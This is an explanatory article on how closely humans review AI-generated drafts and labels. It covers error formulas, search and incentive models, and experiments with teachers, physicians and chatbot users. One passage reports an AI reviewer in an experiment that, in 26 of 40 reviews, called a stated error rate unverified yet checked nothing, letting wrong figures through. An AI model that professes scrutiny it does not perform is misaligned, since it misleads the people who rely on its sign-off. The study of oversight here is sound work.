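# Close and Superficial Human Review of AI-Generated Content

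## What separates close review from superficial review

In human review of AI-generated content, a person examines an AI system's output, such as text, code, a summary or a label, before anyone relies on it. The review usually ends with a recorded sign-off, in which the reviewer approves the output and takes responsibility for it. What reviewers do before signing off varies a great deal, and the sign-off seldom records it.

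*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which two analysts receive the same AI-drafted brief, a page of figures from three companies' filings that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads only the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Lijo argues that the second analyst has only deferred the other twenty-eight minutes of work, and that how much extra time the errors take will depend on who finds them. If both analysts signed their briefs, the client would have a more immediate problem, because nothing on the page would show which brief had been checked and which still contained two wrong figures.

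Close review means checking an output's content against its sources, the rules or one's own independent judgement before approving it. Independent judgement matters where no source exists, as when a reviewer decides whether a post is abusive. Superficial review means approving an output after a skim or no reading, without a check that could have revealed an error. The lack of such a check matters more than the effort spent. An analyst who spends half an hour polishing a brief's prose but never opens a filing to check its figures has reviewed those figures superficially.

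Close and superficial review are the ends of a scale. The version of the brief that Lijo later used for an experiment has nine figures: revenue, net income and operating margin for each company. A reviewer might check all nine, or three, or only the one that looks odd. Review can also be close in one respect and superficial in another, as when a programmer runs the tests on AI-written code but does not read it.

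### Light review as a declared choice

A review that is less than full can be acceptable, and translators had terms for this well before chatbots. They call the correction of machine translation post-editing. The International Organization for Standardization's standard 18587 (ISO, 2017) distinguishes two levels. Full post-editing aims for a text comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing aims only for a comprehensible one. The choice depends on the purpose of the text. The standard sets requirements only for full post-editing and gives guidance on light post-editing in an annex.

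The post-editing standard ISO 18587 is being revised. In September 2026, the German standards body DIN (2026) published a draft that covers "non-human translation output", including generative AI output, and keeps an annex on light post-editing. Crossley reports in *ISO 18587*, an account of the revision for the Association of Translation Companies, that customers' specifications will guide the choice of post-editing level.

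Light post-editing lowers the standard for style but not for accuracy. *A Short Guide to Post-Editing* (Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra, 2021) sets out the guidelines of TAUS, an industry body, which let a light post-editor leave clumsy or even ungrammatical sentences alone. The guidelines still require the post-editor to make sure that the meaning matches the source and that the machine has added and omitted nothing. This means reading the source text, so light post-editing counts as close review for accuracy.

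Superficial review resembles monolingual post-editing, in which the editor corrects a translation without looking at the original. Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra describe a 2016 experiment in which twelve professionals and twelve students worked on six texts from English into German, sometimes translating from scratch, sometimes post-editing machine translation with the source, and sometimes post-editing without it. Errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation were about equally common in all three conditions, but content errors were much more common when the editors worked without the source. The experiment used an older, statistical form of machine translation. Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra expect the more fluent output of neural systems to make content errors harder to find, even for editors who have the source.

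Drawing on experience at the translation company Welocalize, Nunziatini and Marg (2020) write in *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels* that people often take "light" and "full" post-editing to describe the editor's effort, when the terms describe the quality of the final text. If the raw machine translation is good in Spanish and poor in Finnish, reaching the same quality will take much more work in Finnish. They address this by agreeing with each client beforehand which types of error are acceptable, and how many. One client wanted light post-editing of help articles but needed product names to stay in English, so the company added that check to the instructions.

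An agreement of this kind makes light review legitimate because the client knows what nobody has checked. The analyst who spent six minutes on the review had no such agreement, so the client will take the analyst's signature to mean that the figures were checked.

### The reviewer's two errors

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 participants tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure labelled on screen as coming from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. Accepting a wrong suggestion is undercorrection, and rejecting or changing a right one is overcorrection. The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer accepts, and the overcorrection rate is the share of right suggestions that the reviewer rejects or changes. The detection rate, the share of the errors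 present that the reviewer finds, is one minus the undercorrection rate. An error still in the output after review is an escaped error. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* makes the same distinction for factory inspectors, who can class a good item as defective or pass a defective one.

Two tendencies lead reviewers to undercorrect. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Anchoring is the tendency for a first suggestion to influence later judgements. Automation bias keeps the analyst from opening the filing at all. Anchoring can mislead an analyst who does open it. For example, after reading a revenue of 4.2 million in the draft, they look for that figure, find it in the year-to-date column and stop, although the brief was about the quarter.

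Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* describes two ways the US National Center for Health Statistics checked the codes its staff assigned to medical records. In dependent verification, the checker looks for mistakes in the code already entered. In independent verification, the checker codes the record again without seeing the first code, and someone then compares the two. According to Harris, dependent checkers were biased towards the first coder's work. Dependent verification was good enough for simple items such as sex, age or place of birth, but medical coding, which takes long training, needed independent verification.

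Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, likewise report that dependent verification tends to find only a fraction of the errors. Independent verification finds more, but it costs more, requires more administration and introduces errors of its own. For a long time, the Center had three people code the same sample of records and took the majority answer as correct. Harris cites a study of mortality records in which the majority answer was correct 98.5% of the time when all three coders agreed, but slightly less than 80% when only two did.

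Review of AI output is nearly always dependent, since the reviewer starts from the machine's answer. In data work the usual form is pre-annotation, in which a machine proposes a label and a human annotator accepts or corrects it. Beck and colleagues, drawing on Lyberg and colleagues, explain that this invites undercorrection because people try to save mental effort and expect a system's answers to follow some logic, so they give its suggestions the benefit of the doubt. The resulting labels often become reference labels (often called ground truth), which developers treat as correct when they train or score a model. If an annotator has accepted a wrong reference label, a model that repeats the mistake will be scored as correct.

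### How many errors remain

A short formula combines the machine's errors with the reviewer's. Let *q* be the machine's error rate, *s* the reviewer's detection rate and *f* the overcorrection rate. The share of items that are wrong after review is then

*e* = *q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*f*

The first term counts the AI's errors that the reviewer misses, and the second counts correct answers that the reviewer makes wrong. The formula assumes that reviewers correctly fix every error they find. If a reviewer sometimes replaces one wrong figure with another, *s* should count only the errors fixed correctly.

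If a machine assigns 10,000 labels and gets 5% of them wrong, 500 labels are wrong and 9,500 are right. A close reviewer who finds 90% of the errors misses 50. If the same reviewer also changes 1% of the right labels, that adds 95 errors, for a total of 145. A superficial reviewer who finds 20% of the errors and never changes a right label leaves 400. An overcorrection rate of zero is realistic for such a reviewer, since Harris notes that dependent checkers almost never changed a correct code to an incorrect one.

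If the machine improves to an error rate of 0.5%, only 50 labels are wrong before review. The close reviewer then misses 5 of those and makes an average of 99.5 correct labels wrong. This leaves about 104 wrong labels, about twice as many as with no review.

| Machine's error rate | Wrong labels with no review | After superficial review (*s* = 20%, *f* = 0) | After close review (*s* = 90%, *f* = 1%) |
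|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 145 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 40 | about 104 |

Review reduces the number of errors only when *q* is greater than *f*/(*s* + *f*). For this close reviewer, the threshold is an error rate of about 1.1%, but the superficial reviewer already leaves fewer errors than the close one when the rate is below about 1.4%. Careful review can still be useful when the machine is accurate, because the damage comes from overcorrection, which can be contained. In the second case, the close reviewer rejects about 145 labels out of 10,000. If a second person checked only those and always decided correctly, 5 wrong labels would remain instead of 104. The Center for Health Statistics did something similar from 1982, when it went from three coders to two and sent their disagreements to an adjudicator.

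The formula also assumes that every error is equally serious and that *s* and *f* are fixed, but real reviewers may check less carefully as the machine improves. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

### Signs of how closely someone reviewed

Managers and researchers rarely know *s*, so they rely instead on what they can record: the time the reviewer spent, the edits made, the sources opened, the share of outputs rejected and the number of seeded errors found. A seeded error is a mistake that someone adds on purpose to test whether reviewers find it.

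Time is the easiest of these to collect and the least informative. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, time on the task had practically no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04), and participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they answered correctly or not. In a regression that controlled for participants' attitudes to AI, their demographics and the experimental conditions, more time was associated with higher accuracy and less undercorrection, but also with more overcorrection. Time is more useful for ruling out close review than for confirming it. Lijo's experiment put the time needed to look up one figure at three minutes. At that rate, checking nine figures takes 27 minutes, and an analyst who signs after six minutes can have checked two at most.

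A reviewer who edits a text may have changed only the commas. In the 2016 translation experiment, the monolingual post-editors left about as few surface mistakes as anyone else, but errors of content remained in their texts.

A log of the sources a reviewer opened is better evidence of close review, because opening a source could have exposed an error. Lijo had an AI model review AI-drafted briefs, using a tool that displayed one line of one company's accounts at a time. The model corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it opened a line that would expose the error. All 16 wrong figures that it missed were in reviews where it opened no such line. This result is unusually clean, and it comes from an AI model with a very narrow tool. A person who opens a long filing may look at the wrong page, or find the right page and misread it because of what the draft says.

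The rejection rate depends on both the reviewer's care and the machine's quality. In the worked example, the close reviewer rejects 545 of 10,000 labels when the machine errs 5% of the time, but only about 145 when it errs 0.5% of the time. The superficial reviewer rejects 100 at the 5% error rate. A low rejection rate can therefore mean a careless reviewer or a good machine. A high rate does not prove careful review either, because someone who rejected 545 labels at random would match the close reviewer's rate but find only about 27 of the 500 errors.

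Of these five signs, only seeded errors measure detection directly. A detection rate is the number of errors found divided by the number present, which is unknown in ordinary work but known when someone has planted the errors. If a reviewer finds 45 of 50 seeded errors, the estimate of *s* is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 78% to 97%. The idea goes back at least to a 1959 paper, cited by Harris, on estimating a process average "by means of controlled errors".

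The estimate holds for errors like the ones planted, and Lijo warns that seeded errors can overstate detection. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer caught 89% of the errors that replaced one company's figure with another's, which left the same number in the draft twice. It caught between 44% and 67% of the other kinds, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong period. A tester who plants mostly conspicuous mistakes will therefore overestimate how many errors the reviewer catches. Seeded errors also leave *f* unmeasured, so a full test needs some items the tester knows are correct.

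Most sign-offs are unedited approvals, and an unedited approval doesn't prove that a review was close or superficial. With a machine error rate of 5%, the close reviewer in the example passes 94.6% of labels unchanged and the superficial reviewer passes 99%, so a single unchanged label is very weak evidence. A long run of them is more informative, but only if the machine's error rate is known. At 5%, and with errors scattered at random, the close reviewer would approve a hundred labels in a row without a change about 0.4% of the time, against 37% for the superficial one. At 0.5% the figures are 23% and 90%, so even a hundred straight approvals are weak evidence of skimming. In one part of Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing because the drafts contained no errors, so it returned the same 20 briefs as a reviewer who had opened none of the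 accounts would have.

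## Models of how much checking a reviewer will do

The formula for remaining errors took the reviewer's detection rate as given. Economic models try to explain that rate as a choice, in which reviewers weigh the time checking takes against the harm from the errors it would catch. Psychological accounts start from the limits of attention and from what people come to expect of a machine. In several situations, these accounts predict shallower review than reviewers would choose if they weighed time against harm sensibly.

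### Checking as a search

In a preprint of October 2026, Lijo, an independent researcher, models the reviewer as someone searching for a hidden error. The mathematics comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a person looks steadily, with no better idea of where the error is, the chance of not yet having found it decays exponentially. The chance of finding an error that is present within *V* minutes is therefore

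*s*(*V*) = 1 − exp(−*V*/*k*)

where *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If *k* is five minutes, then five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%.

Let *q* again be the AI's error rate, now counted per draft, *R* the minutes needed to repair an error the reviewer finds, and *c* the minutes that an escaped error costs somebody later, with *c* greater than *R*. The expected cost of checking for *V* minutes is then

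*V* + *q*[*s*(*V*)*R* + (1 − *s*(*V*))*c*]

At the start of the search, one more minute finds an error with a probability of about *q*/*k*, and each error found saves *c* − *R* minutes. The first minute is therefore worth *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes. It pays for itself only if that exceeds one, which happens when the error rate is above the threshold

*q*₀ = *k*/(*c* − *R*)

Each further minute is worth less than the one before, by the factor exp(−*V*/*k*). The reviewer should stop when the next minute would save exactly one minute, which gives a checking time of

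*V* = *k* ln(*q*/*q*₀)

Lijo works an example with *k* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, so an error that escapes review takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong, a reviewer who knows this should check each draft for 12.3 minutes. The reviewer will then find about 92% of the errors, leaving 0.85% of drafts wrong.

By the same formula, a reviewer who thinks the AI errs only 1% of the time checks each draft for about 50 seconds. This finds 15% of the errors and leaves 8.5% of drafts wrong, ten times as many as if the reviewer knew the true error rate. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but loses about 46 minutes to the extra errors (7.6 per hundred drafts, at 600 minutes each), for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. For a reviewer who thinks the AI *m* times better than it is, and who still checks a little, the loss is *k*(*m*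 − 1 − ln *m*). A reviewer who thinks the AI ten times worse than it is loses only about 7 minutes per draft.

### Why a better AI makes the work faster but not cleaner

The same example, worked at other error rates, gives a result that few managers would expect.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time (minutes) | Detection rate | Drafts still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 0.85% |
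| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

The reviewer stops checking once the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.85%, and reaches that point sooner with a better AI. As long as the error rate is above the threshold, improving the AI therefore shortens the checking but leaves the finished work as faulty as before. A lower detection rate after an upgrade doesn't prove that reviewers have become careless, because well-informed reviewers would also find a smaller share of the errors.

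For fewer errors to escape, one of the other quantities has to change, and changing *k*, the search time, usually helps most. If links from each figure to its line in the filing halved *k* to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would fall to 0.42%. At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time would drop from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and half as many errors would escape.

The exact figures depend on strong assumptions: each draft has at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and the reviewer never overcorrects and commits to a checking time in advance. If reviewers instead stop at the first error they find, Lijo calculates that 0.60% of drafts stay wrong at an error rate of 30%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%, so slightly more get through when the AI is better. The escape rate also varies with the error rate under other search curves. The result on over-trust holds for any search curve. A reviewer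 who overestimates the AI never checks more as a result, and never lets fewer errors through.

### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested two of the predictions on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, using the briefs described earlier, which contained nine figures each. The prompt counted each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as a loss of 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worth doing when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

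When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer made more lookups on average as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it checked either every line or none. At an error rate of 2% it checked nothing in three reviews out of four, at 5% it checked every line in about half, and from 10% up it checked every line every time. The logarithmic formula matched the average number of lookups but not the number in any individual review. Partial checks would have had some value, since a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and three lookups caught 48%.

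In the test of over-trust, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure, but the prompt gave the rate as 3%. The AI reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, none survived. Based on the times given in the prompt, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes afterwards. An added instruction to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the record unverified but checked nothing.

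As Lijo says, the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. The AI had a price list and calculated from it, but few human reviewers have such a list or the habit of doing the calculation. The experiment also did not test the constant escape rate, because nine lookups caught every planted error.

### The speed limit that review time sets

Almost regardless of the model's assumptions, a reviewed task takes at least as long as writing the request, waiting for the answer and checking it, however good the draft is. In *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, Axios (2025) reported OpenAI's finding that leading models could do professional tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts, but noted that the figure counted only the models' running time.

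*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of work from 44 occupations, models how review time reduces the speedup from using AI. On its 220 published tasks, an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, which makes it 90 times faster than the expert. Suppose the expert reviews the attempt and redoes the task unless the attempt is better than the expert's own work, as it was 39% of the time. The expected total is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than working alone. Letting the expert request further attempts raises the speedup to 1.39 times. With the older GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, a single attempt made the expert slower than working alone.

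Lijo points out that these low figures assume a failed draft must be completely redone. If every failure were trivial to fix, the speedup would be 404/113.5, or about 3.6 times. A perfect model that answered instantly would reach only 3.7 times. Later models will win more often than GPT-5 did, but the speedup can't exceed that limit while review takes 109 minutes.

Practised reviewers may well need less time, since the 109 minutes come from graders seeing a task for the first time. The limit is still useful for testing claims about productivity. A team that reports a tenfold speedup on work like this can spend at most 36 minutes on each review, a third of what the graders took. It may have found a quicker way to check the work or stopped checking it.

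### When skimming is the right choice

Below the threshold, the best amount of checking is none. Suppose a wrong colour on a slide takes 30 minutes to undo later, and the search and repair times are the same as before. The threshold is then 5/20, or 25%. If an AI gets one slide in ten wrong, a reviewer can sensibly just glance at its slides, because checking them all would take more time than it saves. The same reasoning applies within a document. In Koopman's theory, a searcher with limited time looks only where the target is likely enough to be, so a reviewer can reasonably check the three riskiest figures in a brief and skim the rest.

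This argument requires knowing the AI's error rate, which takes close review to measure. If the true rate were exactly at the 0.85% threshold, the chance that *n* drafts in a row would all be clean is (1 − 0.0085)^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 352. Someone who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below the threshold must therefore closely check 352 drafts of that kind and find no errors. Skimming them and noticing none would be weak evidence. The required number is roughly three divided by the threshold. An AI with an acceptable error rate of 0.5% would pass this test only about 17% of the time.

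When less is at stake, it takes fewer error-free drafts to show that a full check is unnecessary. Lijo's AI drafter, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. If the briefs are independent, its error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At the prices given in the prompt, a full check is worth its cost only when the error rate is above 4.5%, so nobody needed to review those briefs.

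The case for skimming also depends on *c* being a true average that includes rare disasters. In a study by Patwardhan and colleagues, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Suppose 97% of errors cause a loss of 30 minutes and 3% cause a loss of 10,000. The average loss is then 329 minutes, and the threshold drops from 25% to 1.6%. A reviewer who has seen only ordinary errors would skim the work of an AI that needs checking.

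### When the signer does not pay for the error

So far the reviewer has counted all the time lost to an escaped error, whoever loses it. Real signers often lose only part of that time themselves. If the signer in the main example expects to lose 60 of the 600 minutes, with the client or a colleague losing the rest, the signer's own threshold for checking is an error rate of 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. At that rate the signer gains nothing by checking, but skipping the check raises the total time spent or lost, including everyone else's, from about 18 minutes per draft to 60. If the signer's share is smaller than the ten minutes a repair takes, finding an error is worse for them than missing it. Such a signer may approve work unread without any automation bias, even if they know the AI's error rate well.

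Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse this conflict in general form in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. The worker chooses the option that is best for the worker, and the institution bears the consequences. In their illustrative settings, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also bears 30% of the worker's effort cost.

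For a worker who is poor at spotting AI errors, checking isn't worth the effort. Handing the task to the AI lowers the chance of success by ten points, which costs the worker 1.4 units, so any such worker whose effort on the task costs more than that will hand it over unchecked. The institution then loses 2.6 units and recovers at most 1.5, because no worker's effort costs more than 5 units in these settings. A better AI can leave the institution worse off. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the worker's loss falls to 0.7 units, and a worker whose effort costs 1 unit stops doing the task by hand. The institution loses 1.3 units on that worker and recovers only 0.3. It benefits from workers who are good at checking, because they combine the AI's speed with fewer errors.

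The shift can also be sudden, because the worker's payoff in this model is proportional to the share of tasks delegated. The worker therefore does best by delegating every task or none, and a small change in the worker's skill or the AI's can make a careful worker stop checking. The change becomes gradual when Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows with delegation. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate more and do more damage. Paying workers for observable checking reduces the problem, provided the payment is based on the sources they open and not the time they spend.

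### Attention and expectation

The economic models allow for selfish or misinformed reviewers but assume that reviewers can always concentrate. In the search model, for example, *k* is the same for the tenth draft as for the first. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) doubted that people who supervise automated industrial plants can sustain their concentration. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on something where very little happens for more than about half an hour. At 12 minutes a draft, a reviewer would reach that limit during the third draft. Reading a document is more active than watching a dial, so the limit may not carry over exactly, but a long queue of nearly perfect drafts comes close to the conditions she described.

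She also noted that operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Plants tried to hold their attention by making them keep a log of readings, but people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. A reviewer can likewise spend the full 12 minutes on a draft without noticing what it says. Her deepest objection is that when people install a machine because human judgement is not good enough, the person who must decide whether to accept its decisions has "an impossible task". Under the search model, enough time will expose any error, but a reviewer will not find an error beyond their competence however long they look.

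*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews earlier studies and finds that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A rational reviewer with other work waiting would also check less, because the time could go to that work, but would check more when an important document arrived. A reviewer whose attention has shifted to other tasks is less certain to do so.

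The best-measured effect is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe how, when targets are rare, searchers give up sooner and demand more evidence before calling something a target. Earlier research identifies the second change as the main one, and it means that a person can look straight at an error and pass it. Studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

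Rational reviewers also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, so a rising miss rate fits both kinds of account. The two make different predictions when errors are rare and very harmful. Suppose that 1% of drafts are wrong and an escaped error wastes 1,000 hours. With *k* and *R* as before, the best checking time is about 24 minutes, and the reviewer should miss fewer than 1% of the errors. If that reviewer missed 30%, as Wolfe's searchers did, about 36 times as many errors would escape. Higher stakes may improve detection less than the economic model implies. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, how often a target appeared affected searchers more than the reward for finding it, although a larger reward for the rare targets did improve their detection.

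It is unclear how far the effect extends to checking AI drafts, partly because reviewers at work seldom learn what they missed. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and blood-cell images in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Reviewers who don't get this feedback might therefore show less of the effect, but they would also never find out how good the AI is.

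### How checking changes with experience

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) presents a process model that links how trust and skill change as people work with an AI. It describes someone who judges whether evidence supports a claim, sees an AI assistant's verdict, and then reads a correct explanation. The person's estimate of the assistant's reliability is a weighted average of what they heard at the start and what they have seen since. For example, suppose a person hears that the assistant is right 80% of the time and gives this statement the weight of ten observed verdicts. After 24 correct verdicts in a row, their estimate is (8 + 24)/34, or 94%.

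In Trattner's model, a person is less likely to check the evidence when they think the assistant is more reliable or when checking takes more effort, and more likely to check when they are confident in their own judgement. Each check strengthens the person's memory of the rule they used, which fades between uses. Reading the explanation without checking strengthens it much less. In the simulations, simulated people checked an average of 16% of claims when they believed the assistant was always right, 40% when they had heard that it made errors but never encountered one, and 57% when it did make errors.

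In this model, unlike the search model, how much a reviewer checks now affects how well they can check later. If lost practice doubled *k* from 5 minutes to 10, a reviewer who still spent 12.3 minutes on a draft would find 71% of the errors instead of 92%. A reviewer who minimises the cost of each draft separately ignores this effect, and so checks too little over the years even with a perfect estimate of the AI's error rate. Bainbridge similarly worried that the successors of plant operators who had learned the work by hand would not have those skills.

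Trattner's percentages were calculated from assumed parameters, not observed in people. The model also excludes everyday oversight, where errors go unnoticed and no one then gives the correct explanation. The problem could well be worse there, because a reviewer who misses an error is likely to count the draft as another the AI got right.

### Telling the explanations apart

Nearly all of these models are consistent with reviewers hurrying and missing many errors. Lijo gives the example of consultants who used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly, and who finished faster than a control group but were wrong more often. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have judged, correctly, that a mistake in an experiment would have few consequences for them. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by varying the stakes or by telling participants the error rate. If reviewers trust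 the AI too much, accurate information should make them check for longer. That information would not change the behavior of reviewers who already know the error rate and don't bear the consequences of errors, but they would check more if they bore more of those consequences. If reviewers are limited by their attention, neither change would prevent them from missing some errors.

The models show which quantities matter and in which direction, but not their values. The five minutes and ten hours in Lijo's example are illustrations, and no one has measured them for a typical office. The available data can be thin. Huang and colleagues, for example, fitted their model to one clinician's readings of 38 patient cases and inferred a detection rate of 9%. The AI alone had diagnosed 14 cases entirely correctly and the clinician working with it 15, so the estimate depends on a single case. Huang and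 colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of method rather than a test of the theory.

The easiest unknown quantity to measure may be *k*. A manager could plant errors in a set of drafts, give reviewers five, ten or twenty minutes per draft, and compare the detection rates. If the rate levels off well below 100%, more time will not help reviewers find the remaining errors.

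## Experiments on people who check AI output unaided

Several experiments have tested how well people find known errors in AI output. People also overlook mistakes in each other's work, so a detection rate without a comparison group does not show how much of the problem comes from the AI.

### Professionals reviewing work in their own field

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece to review an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. The teachers had a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told a random subset of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI grading system had. Each teacher then gave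 their own mark.

Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. In the harsh version, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points when they thought the mark came from a colleague and 1.58 when they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Their main result, that teachers' marks were 22% further from the fair mark under the AI label, is based on this estimate. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

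About half of the three-point error remained under either label, even though the teachers could work out the fair mark from the list with simple arithmetic. No group graded the exercise without seeing a suggested mark, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error came from anchoring and how much from the teachers' own views of what the work deserved.

In the lenient version, the AI label made no significant difference. Teachers were off by 1.93 points with a colleague's mark and 1.81 with the AI's. The confidence interval for that difference, from −0.63 to 0.41, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between the harsh and lenient versions. They suggest that teachers see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than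 for the effect itself, because they asked teachers about competence only after the grading, and teachers in both versions rated the AI as less able than the colleague.

The teachers had taught for about 20 years on average, and the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account from Megalokonomou's university, describes younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The paper's claims are more cautious because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap with those of their counterparts. The experiment's main weakness is that its task was artificial. Each teacher marked one exercise, no real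 student was affected, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

Physicians did poorly in a smaller but more realistic simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025). The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four of the replies contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that one got a drug's name wrong and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

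PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a digest for clinicians, reports that 20 physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of four faulty AI drafts on average. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. An edited reply was therefore no guarantee that anyone had checked its medical content. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts.

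The simulation had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have missed the same errors in a colleague's draft, or made them when writing the reply themselves. The sample was also small. If seven of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 15% to 59%. The detection rate could be lower in practice if faulty drafts are rarer than the four in 18 used here, or higher because real patients are at risk.

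### Taking a wrong answer over one's own

Several experiments measure how often people adopt a wrong answer from an AI they can consult. This task differs from reviewing a finished document, but researchers can easily add a comparison group by having some participants answer the same questions without AI.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants, using problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave offered participants a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation. Participants could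 choose whether to consult the chatbot and were free to ignore its answers.

In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8% of the time, a detection rate of about 20%. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender". Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

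The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points relative to the comparison group across all the problems, but participants consulted it on only 52.8% of them. Assuming it had no effect on the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the problems where they consulted it. So roughly a third of the wrong answers that participants adopted replaced right ones, and the others didn't change the score.

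Participants also rejected 7.3% of the chatbot's correct answers. By the formula for remaining errors, a reviewer who rejects 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones reduces the number of errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 27% of the time; below that rate, accepting every answer would leave fewer errors.

Payment and feedback improved the participants' judgement. In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted more of the right ones. The threshold error rate, above which their review would help, falls to about 16%. But they solved only 45.5% of problems where the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% on a problem without the chatbot.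 Since Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, it is unclear which helped more.

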